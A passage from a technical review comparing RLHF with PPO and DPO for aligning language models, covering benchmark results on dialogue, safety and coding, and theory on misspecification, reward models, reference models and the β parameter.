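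The paper's own method, DP3O, trains only on the original answers. It blends each either-or label with the separate reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the answer labeled as better. DP3O scored 68.0%, so using the reward model closed about half the gap without any fresh answers.

*A Technical Survey* attributes part of RLHF's robustness to the separate reward model, which has a "smoothing effect" that keeps it from overfitting noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they flipped labels at random. DPO's implicit reward could memorize them all, while a separate reward model of the same size could not. But smoothing has limits. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, it fell to 11.3%, far below offline DPO's 37.6%, because the damaged reward model was labeling all the new pairs.

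### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of PPO-based RLHF and DPO. On HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset, PPO's answer won 42% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and DPO's won 30%, with 28% ties. Human judges preferred PPO by 45% to 29%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28% with GPT-4 as the judge and 38% to 33% with human judges.

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a lead as large as 42 to 30 about one time in five. The human verdict is further evidence of a real difference, as are the scores from a reward model not used in training: 0.718 for PPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for DPO.

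The team's second dialogue test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The team wanted a model that put safety first. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's creators, and the safety rate is the share of answers that an automatic evaluator classified as safe.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
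|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | Supervised only | −2.26 | 46.5% |
| | DPO | −2.70 | 93.1% |
| | Iterative DPO | −2.79 | 100.0% |
| | PPO | +0.66 | 98.6% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Supervised only | −2.12 | 52.1% |
| | DPO | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| | Iterative DPO | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| | PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

All three methods made the models much safer, but only PPO also made them more helpful. However, the Llama 2 comparison does not use the same training data for PPO and DPO. The PPO scores come from the full data, while the DPO scores are identical to those of a run on filtered data, from which the team had removed every pair of two safe answers or two unsafe ones. A model trained on the remaining pairs can learn to be safe, but not how to choose the more helpful of two safe answers.

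When the team also trained PPO on the filtered data, it scored −8.04 for helpfulness and 94.9% for safety, worse than DPO on both. The model often refused to answer, since refusing is always safe. Trained on the full data from the same starting model, PPO reached a safety rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.8% for DPO. PPO's advantage on this dataset therefore depended on data that taught the reward model about helpfulness.

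### Programming contests

The widest gaps in the same paper are on coding tasks. On CodeContests, the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The team checked them against the public examples and submitted ten to the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2%, and DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced many meaningless fragments of code.

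On APPS, PPO's advantage over the supervised model grew with model size. At 7 billion parameters, the PPO model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0%. At 34 billion, it was 5.8 points ahead. Iterative DPO did worse than the supervised model at all three sizes tested.

These results are weak evidence that RLHF is robust because PPO's reward on the code tasks came from test cases, a near-perfect signal that human preferences don't provide. The experiments don't test whether a reward model trained on people's choices can accurately score unfamiliar answers.

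The accurate reward does not fully explain PPO's lead, since iterative DPO on APPS also used pairs labeled with the same kind of test cases. PPO also trained for longer, making 16 passes through the code data, and the team kept the best checkpoint. DPO made one pass because its performance deteriorated with training.

### Both methods on identical data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* offers a more even comparison, starting both methods from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 2. For each of five datasets, the team trained one model with DPO, then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to run PPO on the same prompts. PPO generated extra answers but had no extra labels. The team cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Each cell below gives DPO's score, then PPO's.

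| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
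| UltraFeedback | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 61.0 / 62.2 |
| Average PPO lead | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO with all five datasets, though never by more than 1.2 points. Its lead was most consistent in coding, where the supervised model scored 45.1. PPO improved on that score with every dataset, while DPO fell below it with three.

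The safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. On the other four datasets, PPO was on average 0.2 points less safe than DPO. The team suspects that Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Both methods scored below the supervised model's 91.8 on safety, but PPO's drop was about half as large. This is direct evidence that PPO can withstand bad data better than DPO, but it comes from only one dataset.

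Nectar, a dataset of AI-labeled comparisons, accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning and most of its loss in truthfulness. The team also noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through math problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback, the best of them, added 4.2 points to the supervised model's score. Using PPO instead on the same data added another 1.2. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion added 0.6, mostly through better scores in grade-school mathematics.

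That last result weakens the case for RLHF. The team also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the supervised model. Picking with the 70-billion-parameter reward model improved the score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. If PPO's robustness comes from a reward model that can score new answers accurately, a much better reward model should have improved the trained policy by more than 0.6 points.

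*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, recommends PPO when the preference data cover few of the answers a model might give. It also cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data are good. That paper's scores don't support this, since PPO's lead on UltraFeedback was as large as on any other dataset.

A smaller test on Llama 3 8B produced a similar gap. DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9 with a reward model of the same size, and PPO 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. But when the team changed PPO's prompts to include more mathematics and coding, PPO with the larger reward model dropped to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. PPO can thus be brittle too, because its results can depend on the choice of these prompts, a setting that offline DPO doesn't have. PPO was also much slower. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took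 nine hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus about ten hours to train the reward model.

### Newer comparisons

The gap persists on newer models when DPO is offline, but it can close when DPO trains on fresh answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of DPO with GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated DPO's training answers. For general instructions, the same reward model scored the answers in every run, including the offline run, where all the answers came from the starting model.

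On AlpacaEval, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, GRPO 75.2% and fully online DPO 83.1%. Online DPO still won 81.6% when the copy of the model that generates responses was updated every ten steps instead of every step. On 500 mathematics problems with checkable answers, offline DPO solved 53.7%, GRPO 58.1% and online DPO 58.7%. But GRPO led online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

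Because the reward model stayed the same, the improvement over offline DPO must come from the fresh answers. Zhang and colleagues kept the answers the same and found that a separate reward model also helped. RLHF appears to benefit from both fresh answers and a separate reward model, and DPO can adopt both without changing its loss. The mathematics result also suggests that iterative DPO failed on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments more because of the setup than because of the loss function.

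Online DPO gives up some of DPO's stability. Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent sudden divergence in DPO training, and on general instructions they found updates every 100 steps too unstable to use. Answers also grew longer because the reward model favored length. Training with online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%, so a large gain on one benchmark can accompany a loss on another.

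*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared the methods on grade-school mathematics using Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with one version of GRPO solved 58.0% of problems, and one trained with DPO solved 49.1%. Scores varied by only about 0.6 points between random seeds, too little to explain the gap. These runs had no KL penalty, so it cannot explain the advantage either. Two other versions of GRPO did worse than DPO, at 39.6% and 5.2%.

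The advantage did not hold under other conditions. At 0.5 billion parameters, the best GRPO version scored 32.5%, slightly behind DPO at 34.0%. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the five methods Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another. Li ran no online reinforcement learning on the larger models. The ranking of the offline methods reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, going from worst to best. Results from small models may therefore be a poor guide to large ones, and the head-to-head tests on dialogue and general instructions all used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

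## The case that it depends on which model is the weak one

On a third view, neither method is better in general. RLHF fits a reward model to people's choices, while DPO fits the policy itself, so each method suffers when the model it fits is too limited to capture those choices. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences case by case in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

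Shi and colleagues' central idea is *misspecification*. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can represent the true reward behind people's choices, and a policy is misspecified if no setting can represent $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for that reward. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so that only misspecification matters. They score each policy by the objective that RLHF and DPO share, using the true reward.

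### One example, four outcomes

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Two are good, with a reward of 1, and the third is bad, with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 0.1.

The limit in this example forces a model to place the bad answer halfway between the two good ones. A reward model with this limit must give the bad answer the average of the good answers' rewards. A policy with it can only multiply the good answers' probabilities by $e^{u}$ and $e^{-u}$, for some number $u$, and the bad answer's by 1, and then rescale all three. The table shows how often the final policy gives the bad answer.

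| Which model has the limit | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Policy only | 0.005% | 33.3% |
| Reward model only | 33.3% | 0.002% |
| Both | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With no limits, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds $\pi^*$. The same policy minimizes DPO's loss, so the methods tie.

When only the policy is limited, RLHF's reward model still learns that the third answer is bad. The policy cannot favor both good answers at once, but it can make one of them so likely that the other two almost never appear. That loses some variety but scores well on the objective. DPO picks the $u$ whose implicit rewards best match people's choices. A positive $u$ fits the pairs in which the first answer beat the bad one but mispredicts those in which the second answer beat it. The best compromise is $u=0$, which leaves the policy identical to the reference model. Raising the true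 reward or changing β does not change this.

Training on newly sampled answers does not help DPO in this example. Shi and colleagues gave online DPO true preference labels for such answers, which is more than a developer with a learned reward model would have. In a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, their numerical calculations showed online DPO ending at the same poor policy as offline DPO. When the policy drifts towards one of the two good answers, comparisons between the two pull it back, because people choose between them at random.

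When only the reward model is limited, it is subject to the same compromise and gives all three answers the same reward. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimize, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO doesn't use the reward model, and its unrestricted policy recovers $\pi^*$.

### When both models fall short

Shi and colleagues prove that if RLHF's separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express exactly the same reward functions, but not the true one, both methods learn the same wrong reward and therefore the same policy.

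Online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO in this case. In another version of the example, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and $u$ must stay between −2 and 2. RLHF and offline DPO both produce a policy that gives the best answer about 59% of the time. Online DPO raises this to about 87%, the highest rate possible for this policy. As the middle answer becomes rare, so do the pairs that contain it, and they no longer limit the policy's improvement.

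If the reward model and the policy model differ in flexibility, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model cannot express the true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 but can express 2, 2 and 0. It learns these exaggerated rewards, which still move the policy in the right direction, while DPO stays at the reference model.

The opposite example restricts the policy to $u \geq 10$. The exaggerated reward then pushes RLHF past the optimum at $u = 10$ to about $u = 20$, while DPO stops at the optimum. DPO scores higher, but only by about 0.000005 on a score of 0.89. Such examples prove that no general ranking exists, but they don't show that the differences matter in practice.

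### When DPO makes the policy worse

In the examples so far, DPO at worst leaves the policy unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case in which DPO training lowers the policy's average reward.

DPO finds, among all the reward functions its policy can express, the one that best predicts people's choices, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights affect the result only if the policy cannot express the true reward, in which case they determine which errors DPO makes.

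With the same limited policy, β at 1 and rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the second answer is the best. If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO fits the gap between them by setting $u$ to about 1, which raises the first answer's probability from 33% to 67%. But this policy can't raise the first answer's probability without lowering the second's, so the best answer falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If most pairs had compared the first answer with the second, $u$ would have been about −0.5 and the best answer would have risen to 51%.

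The result does not depend on noisy labels, a poor optimizer or answers that the reference model never gives. RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same limited policy would have favored the second answer. Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF cannot lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number that can account for preferences the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts these numbers to reward changes that would not alter RLHF's solution, at least when the policy stays close to the reference model.

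The AuxDPO experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains are consistent with the theory, but AuxDPO's extra numbers may help for other reasons. The experiments compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its relatives, so they do not show whether it closes the gap with RLHF.

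### Why the policy has the harder target

Shi and colleagues argue that misspecification is more likely in the policy than in a reward model of the same size. A reward model has to score only finished answers. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to represent how promising each partial answer is. That value is

$$q^*(\text{partial answer}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r/\beta}\big],$$

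where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the answer, and $r$ is the reward of the completed answer.

Suppose the reward is 1 if an answer ends well and 0 if it ends badly. The reference model ends well 10% of the time after opening A and 50% of the time after opening B. At β = 0.5, the value of A is about 0.25 and the value of B is about 0.72. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing B over A by about 2.6, even though the reward doesn't depend on the opening. A reference model that ended well at different rates would change these values without changing the reward.

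This may explain why small reward models often work well. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

RLHF's policy has to reach the same target, but it can train on as many new answers as the developer is willing to generate, with the reward model scoring each one. Offline DPO has to learn the target from the human comparisons alone.

### What a limited dataset adds

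The harder target can put DPO at a disadvantage even when both models can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple task with two-token answers. The first token has $d$ features, but its reward is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The value that the policy has to learn also depends on the reference model's probabilities for the second token, which can involve all $d$ features.

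They measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward difference between the two answers of a pair. With $n$ preference pairs,

$$\text{DPO's error} \;\geq\; \text{order } \frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{RLHF's reward error} \;\leq\; \text{order } \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}.$$

The RLHF bound applies to a reward model trained with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The DPO bound holds for any way of fitting the policy, since DPO's target is not sparse.

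These bounds separate the two methods only while the first is larger than the second. Squaring both and rearranging gives

$$n < \frac{d^2}{k\log d}.$$

For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, the limit is about a million pairs, ignoring constants. With 100,000 pairs, DPO's bound is about 0.10 and RLHF's is about 0.03. The theorem also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d$, which here means roughly 10,000 pairs.

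Beyond a million pairs, the bounds no longer show that RLHF is better, but they don't show that DPO overtakes it either. In the same setting, a reward model without the penalty also has an error of at most order $d/n$.

The separation is narrower for the quality of the final policy. RLHF's shortfall is at most of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ and DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Without those factors, the bounds favor RLHF only up to about 48,000 pairs in the same example.

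How much the result matters in practice depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward is sparse, which Shi and colleagues believe is common but do not test on human preferences. The second is that reward-model training finds the few features that matter. Standard training doesn't use the theorem's penalty, although it may also tend towards simple solutions.

### Writing answers and checking them

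Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, had already proposed a broader version of this argument. They reasoned that a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the pairs it learned from, and that new answers from the policy add none. RLHF and DPO should therefore give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions. The researchers prove this under idealized conditions.

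Swamy and colleagues found a difference in practice when they trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model from the same starting model on the same pairs. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on these new pairs with the same settings. GPT-4o preferred this online version's summaries to the first policy's, even though the online training used no further human labels.

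The team then tested several explanations for the benefit. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online stage barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from more training examples. A second stage of online training also improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the reward model did not need unusually varied data.

The remaining explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than writing one. If training finds simple reward functions more easily than complicated ones, RLHF has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, rather than all policies as DPO does.

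This predicts that RLHF's advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing, and two experiments supported it. When the model wrote summaries of only two words, online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other experiment, the reward was the overlap between the model's summary and one written by a person, and online training brought no improvement. To judge that overlap, a reward model has to have learned the person's summary, and a policy that had learned it could copy it.

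Both tasks differ from ordinary summarization in other ways, so the experiments support the explanation but don't prove it. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough preference data. But in ordinary summarization, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points whether the team used all of the dataset or only part of it. The team suggests that even the full dataset was far too small.

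### The implicit reward as a judge

If RLHF benefits from learning something simpler than DPO does, its reward model should also judge answers better than DPO's implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left this question open, though its early results suggested that DPO generalized about as well as PPO. Lin and colleagues later found that the implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar datasets.

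Swamy and colleagues found a difference in accuracy even on new pairs from the training distribution. A separate reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward made from the policy's token probabilities without a reference model, and then by DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many summaries. Building the reward out of token probabilities seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, and measuring it against a reference model seems to reduce it further.

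Razin and colleagues produced a much more extreme failure. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, using four answers of each type. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had reversed its ranking.

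They attribute the reversals to competition between tokens. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing lowers the probability of other words that could appear in the same place, including other ways of agreeing. A separate reward model avoids this competition because it can score any number of answers highly at once. The test used only eight answers, so it shows the mechanism but not how often ordinary preference data cause such reversals.

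The two teams disagree about why the implicit reward is a worse judge. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of what the policy has to learn. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can judge answers correctly without becoming much better at writing them. It can separate right answers from wrong ones by a reward margin of δ while raising the total probability of the right answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model finds a right answer once in a billion attempts, the policy can reach a margin of 3β while finding one only about 20 times in a billion.

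Their experiment with routes through networks, which the model could judge but not write, fits this result. That counts against the complexity explanation, at least as an account of poor judging, but it doesn't refute the claim by Swamy and colleagues that DPO has more trouble learning to write good answers. If anything, it shows that an accurate implicit reward does not guarantee a useful policy.

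### Tests on small models

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and ran each experiment three times. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer.

The results matched the theory. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and online DPO beat RLHF when only the reward model was limited. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, which the team attributes to an especially weak reward model. In other tests, on small datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separate reward models learned more than DPO's implicit reward did.

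The design of these experiments favored the expected outcome in some ways. Online DPO trained on exact choice probabilities computed from the true reward, which no developer has access to. When the reward model was the weak one, RLHF used a deliberately damaged model while DPO had perfect labels, so DPO was almost guaranteed to win. The RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss, so they don't show how PPO's instability would affect the comparison.

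### Earlier results in a new light

The same paper uses its theory to explain earlier comparisons, attributing PPO's lead in Xu and colleagues' experiments to a perfect reward signal. This explanation fits the programming tasks, where test cases supplied the reward, but not the safety dialogues, where PPO used learned reward models.

On this reading, DPO beat PPO in the original film-review experiment because the reward model was weak. But DPO also beat PPO there when PPO trained on the true reward, which a weak reward model cannot explain.

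Shi and colleagues also cite a summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy is limited. In that experiment, online training from the supervised model did only about as well as offline DPO, but online training from the DPO model produced a further improvement.

### How far the evidence carries

The proofs hold at any scale, but they show only what can happen. Whether it happens in a large model depends on how limited that model is for its task. The experiments designed to test these theories trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger policy can represent more, so it should be the weak model less often. Harder tasks and longer answers have the opposite effect, and Swamy and colleagues expect RLHF's advantage to grow on tasks that require long-range planning.

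To find out which model is the weak one, developers can enlarge one and see whether the results improve. They cannot check directly, because they know neither the true reward nor the optimal policy. In the summarization experiments, a reward model much larger than the policy was no better at picking good summaries than one the same size as the policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a larger reward model improved the PPO policy only slightly, so the smaller reward model was probably not the main limit on PPO in those runs.

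## How the reference model and β affect the result

RLHF and DPO both depend on the reference model and on β, which controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that model. If the reference model gives a bad answer a much higher probability than a good one, the optimal policy may do the same, even when the reward is exactly right.

This follows from the closed-form solution that both methods share. A model's *log-probability margin* on a preference pair is its log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one. Let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's margin and $m^*$ the optimal policy's. Taking the logarithm of the solution for each answer and subtracting gives

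$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference margin is −30 and the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2. At β = 0.1 the reward difference adds 20, so the optimal margin is −10 and the optimal policy still favors the rejected answer. At β = 0.05 it adds 40, so the optimal margin is +10 and the policy favors the preferred answer.

A margin of −30 is not unusual, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the margins of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a dataset built from UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of about 47. They calculated that at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would still favor the rejected answer in 45.5% of pairs.

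That percentage depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In their data, the reward gap divided by β averaged 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02 at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the preferred answer 50.5% of the time with a gap that small. If every pair had a gap of 2 and the reference margins were normally distributed around zero, about a third of pairs would stay in the wrong order at β = 0.1 and almost none would at β = 0.01.

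A negative margin can also arise because the preferred answer is longer, since each further token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. A negative margin therefore doesn't always mean that the reference model is poor at ranking answers by quality.

### How sensitive DPO is to β

The formula suggests lowering β when the reference model is poor. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how far β can be lowered. They trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Tülu 2 7B on UltraFeedback, using each starting model as its own reference. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with its own, with a correction for its tendency to favor long answers.

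They also measured two kinds of ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The policy ranks it correctly if the preferred answer now has the higher probability.

| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: implicit reward / policy accuracy | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: implicit reward / policy accuracy |
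|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | – / 43.5% | 8.50% | – / 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 71.8% / 49.5% | 9.38% | 77.3% / 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 74.4% / 51.3% | 9.96% | 77.8% / 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 74.6% / 54.4% | 10.46% | 76.6% / 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 75.1% / 60.5% | 7.86% | 75.8% / 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | 76.6% / 70.4% | degenerate text | 75.0% / 68.0% |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the usual 0.1, but they were close to values that harmed the models. Mistral lost almost four points when β fell from 0.01 to 0.005. Tülu 2 scored best at 0.02 but produced degenerate text at 0.005. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences, such as Mistral's between 0.02 and 0.01, mean little. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also scored best at 0.02, but its scores varied by barely a point until it degenerated at 0.001.

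The implicit reward was about equally accurate at every β, while the policy's accuracy rose steadily as β fell. This is as expected from the formula, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model, whereas the policy's own ranking also includes the reference margin, which a large change can outweigh. But the policies that ranked the most pairs correctly wrote the worst answers of any DPO model in the table, so ranking recorded answers correctly does not guarantee writing good new ones.

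A small β is risky because it requires very large changes in probability. DPO keeps adjusting the policy on a preference pair until the gap in implicit reward is wide enough. To reach a gap of 3, the policy's log-probability margin between the two responses has to move by 30 at β = 0.1 but by 600 at β = 0.005.

Liu and colleagues found that a small share of tokens accounted for much of the change. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability, which helps explain why models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. A token becomes about 22,000 times less likely when its log-probability drops by 10. The KL penalty behind DPO applies to whole answers, so it does little to prevent changes this large in single tokens.

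A comparison of DPO with other methods may understate what DPO can do if it uses only one value of β. For Mistral, the usual β of 0.1 lowered DPO's score by about two points.

### Using a stronger reference model

If the reference model's errors carry over to the policy, a better reference model should help. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference with one of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 (20.55% on the same benchmark) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40%). The table gives the best score across values of β.

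| Trained model | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

The strongest reference model, Llama 3, did not help Mistral-7B, and the other reference harmed Tülu 2, which degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. Mistral-7B shares a base model with the reference that helped it, and Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2, is closer to Llama 3 than to Mistral. Compatibility is a plausible explanation, but four combinations and a gain of just 0.7 points for Tülu 2 are not enough to establish it.

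The reference model does not seem to need the same token vocabulary as the model being trained. Tülu 2 and Llama 3 divide text into tokens differently, but DPO needs only the probability of each whole answer.

Each model, when paired with a suitable reference model, did best at β = 1, far above the usual range. At that value, a reward gap of 2 shifts the optimal margin by only 2, so the policy's target stays close to the reference model's margins. DPO may then work largely by copying the stronger reference model, which would explain why Mistral-7B finished just below its reference. A developer who already has the stronger model gains little from this training unless the trained model has another advantage, such as smaller size.

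However, when Liu and colleagues trained the original Mistral-7B again with its best DPO version as the reference, it scored 16.75%, slightly above the reference's 16.24%, so copying the reference does not fully explain the result.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that a poor reference model also makes DPO stop learning too early. The weight of a pair in DPO's gradient is

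$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $m_\theta$ is the policy's current margin. The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly.

With β at 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the weight is σ(−2), or about 0.119. The policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, but the pair now has less than a quarter of its initial weight of 0.5. Yuan and colleagues call this *premature satisfaction*.

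Pairs with a negative reference margin are common. Yuan and colleagues calculated the margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained on preferences with SimPO. The better models had fewer negative margins, but even the SimPO model had them on about 45% of pairs.

Whether DPO stops prematurely depends on the goal. At β = 0.1, a reference margin of −30 and a policy margin of −10 also give a weight of 0.119, but here −10 is the optimal margin if the reward gap is 2. With that gap, people choose the worse answer 11.9% of the time, and each such choice moves the policy the other way with a weight of 0.881. The opposing updates cancel out on average, so DPO stops at the optimum of the objective it shares with RLHF. A developer who wants every preferred answer to have the higher probability needs a different objective.

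The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), provides one. It replaces the reference margin in DPO's loss with

$$\max(0,\,m_{\text{ref}}).$$

HyPO keeps the usual loss for pairs with a positive reference margin. For the others, it acts as if the reference model gave both answers the same probability. In the example, this raises the optimal margin from −10 to +20.

A test on Llama 3 8B compared HyPO with DPO using the same starting model, reference model and settings. HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons and scored 28.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 24.3% for DPO. The HyPO policy also ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO policy.

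The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. This gain comes from clipping the reference margin and from two other changes, a stronger reference model and an extra margin that every pair must reach. On the Llama 3 models, clipping accounted for about half of the total gain in points.

It is less clear that clipping helped by reducing premature satisfaction, because the controlled test used β = 0.01, at which weights fall slowly. A pair with a reference margin of −30 and a policy margin of −10 still has a weight of 0.45 under DPO, and HyPO raises it only to 0.52. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO strengthens the push in the wrong direction.

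### The claim that DPO and RLHF are only conditionally equivalent

Yang and colleagues use the same problem to make a broader claim, that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the optimal margin $m^*$ is positive on every pair in the data. If it is negative on some pair, they argue, RLHF allows a policy that favors the rejected answer, while DPO keeps pushing the margin up without limit.

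One can test the claim on a single pair that many people have labeled. Suppose they choose the better answer with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, where Δ is the reward gap, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. DPO's expected loss at a policy margin $m$ is then

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}}))=p$, which means that

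$$m=m_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

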